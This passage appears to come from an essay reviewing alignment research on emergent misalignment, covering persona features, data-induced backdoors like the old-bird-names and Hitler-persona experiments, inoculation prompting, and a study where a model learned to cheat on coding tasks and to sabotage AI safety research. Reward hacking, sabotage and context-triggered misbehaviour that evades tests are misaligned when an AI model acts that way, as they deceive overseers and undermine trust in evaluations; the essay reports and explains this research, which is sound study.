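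Whether the model had learned the category "malicious" is less certain. It usually answered even the selected questions acceptably, which a consistently malicious assistant would do only if it were hiding something. The rates alone show a broad change in behaviour, but *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to think the change has a common source. The paper reports a feature in GPT-4o that was most active on text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature made a normal model misaligned, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. This is evidence that the model learned something like "talks as a bad character would", a looser category than having malicious goals.

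### Why the narrow rule loses

In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) studied why training a model to write bad code often changes its other behavior too. They fine-tuned models on narrow sets of harmful answers, including bad medical advice. Ordinary fine-tuning made the models misaligned in general. To get a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, the researchers had to add a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects.

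The general solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one for a change of the same size in the model, and random disturbances to the weights harmed it less. When the researchers continued training the narrow model without the penalty, it drifted back towards general misalignment. The general solution is therefore easier to learn and keep, as strong features were for text classifiers. A pretrained model can already represent bad characters, and fine-tuning can activate that representation everywhere. The narrow solution needs the same change and also something to confine it to medicine.

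### Old names for birds

In the second experiment, from *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 harmless examples. In each one, a user asks for the name of a bird and the assistant gives an outdated one from a nineteenth-century book by the naturalist John James Audubon. The examples fit both "uses old names for birds" and "it is the 19th century".

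The fine-tuned model often answered unrelated questions as if it were living in that century. When asked about recent inventions, for example, it named the electrical telegraph. Models trained on modern bird names did not do this, so the cause was the age of the names and not the subject of birds.

This result is better evidence of a different category than the insecure code result. "It is the 19th century" implies particular answers about technology and politics that don't appear in a list of birds. A general loss of accuracy would have produced errors from no particular period. A century also resembles one of Boyd's clusters, because its inventions, vocabulary and opinions occurred together for historical reasons, and a model trained on old texts will have learned to predict one from another.

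If the training data had included a modern answer to a question about inventions, that example would have counted against the description "it is the 19th century". More old bird names would not have helped to distinguish the two descriptions, since both fit every one of them.

Another experiment from the same paper used 90 facts about a person's life and tastes as training examples. Each fact was harmless and too common to identify anyone, but together they matched Adolf Hitler. The fine-tuned model adopted Hitler's persona and became misaligned more broadly. The learned category is unusually specific, since only one person fits the whole list.

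### Inoculation prompting

In the control with the computer security class, the code was the same, but the request gave the assistant an innocent reason to write it. *Inoculation prompting* uses the same idea as a remedy. Engineers add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. If the instruction asks for insecure code, the examples fit "does what the prompt asks", and the model can learn to produce them without becoming malicious.

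Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) show the effect with two harmless properties in *Inoculation Prompting*. Every answer in their training set was in Spanish and in capital letters. When they kept the same answers but added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training and removed it afterwards, the model answered English questions in English, but still in capitals. Because the instruction already accounted for the Spanish, training put less pressure on the model to change its language in general. The method also greatly reduced the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

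This experiment does show a choice between categories, because only one of two coinciding properties carried over. Its prompt accounts for the property the designers don't want, so they have to know what that property is. The prompts in the text classifier experiments instead name the intended property to direct the model towards it.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) tried inoculation on a more realistic case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks and trained it in environments that Anthropic had used for its own models. The model learned to cheat and also became willing to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage AI safety research. Describing cheating as acceptable in the training prompt made it weaker evidence of general misalignment. The model still cheated almost every time, but the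 wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

Redwood Research suggests why a prompt that permits whatever the grader rewards could help against reward-seeking. Under such a prompt, a model whose goal is to follow its developers' wishes can earn nearly as much reward as one whose only goal is reward, so training is less likely to favour the second. But the prompt has to permit what the grader actually rewards, including anything it rewards through unnoticed mistakes.

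The remedy can also leave the unwanted behaviour in place under narrower conditions. Højmark and colleagues call it partial and cite *Conditional Misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), which found that common remedies can leave emergent misalignment that appears only when something in the context triggers it. A model may pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles the ones it was trained on.
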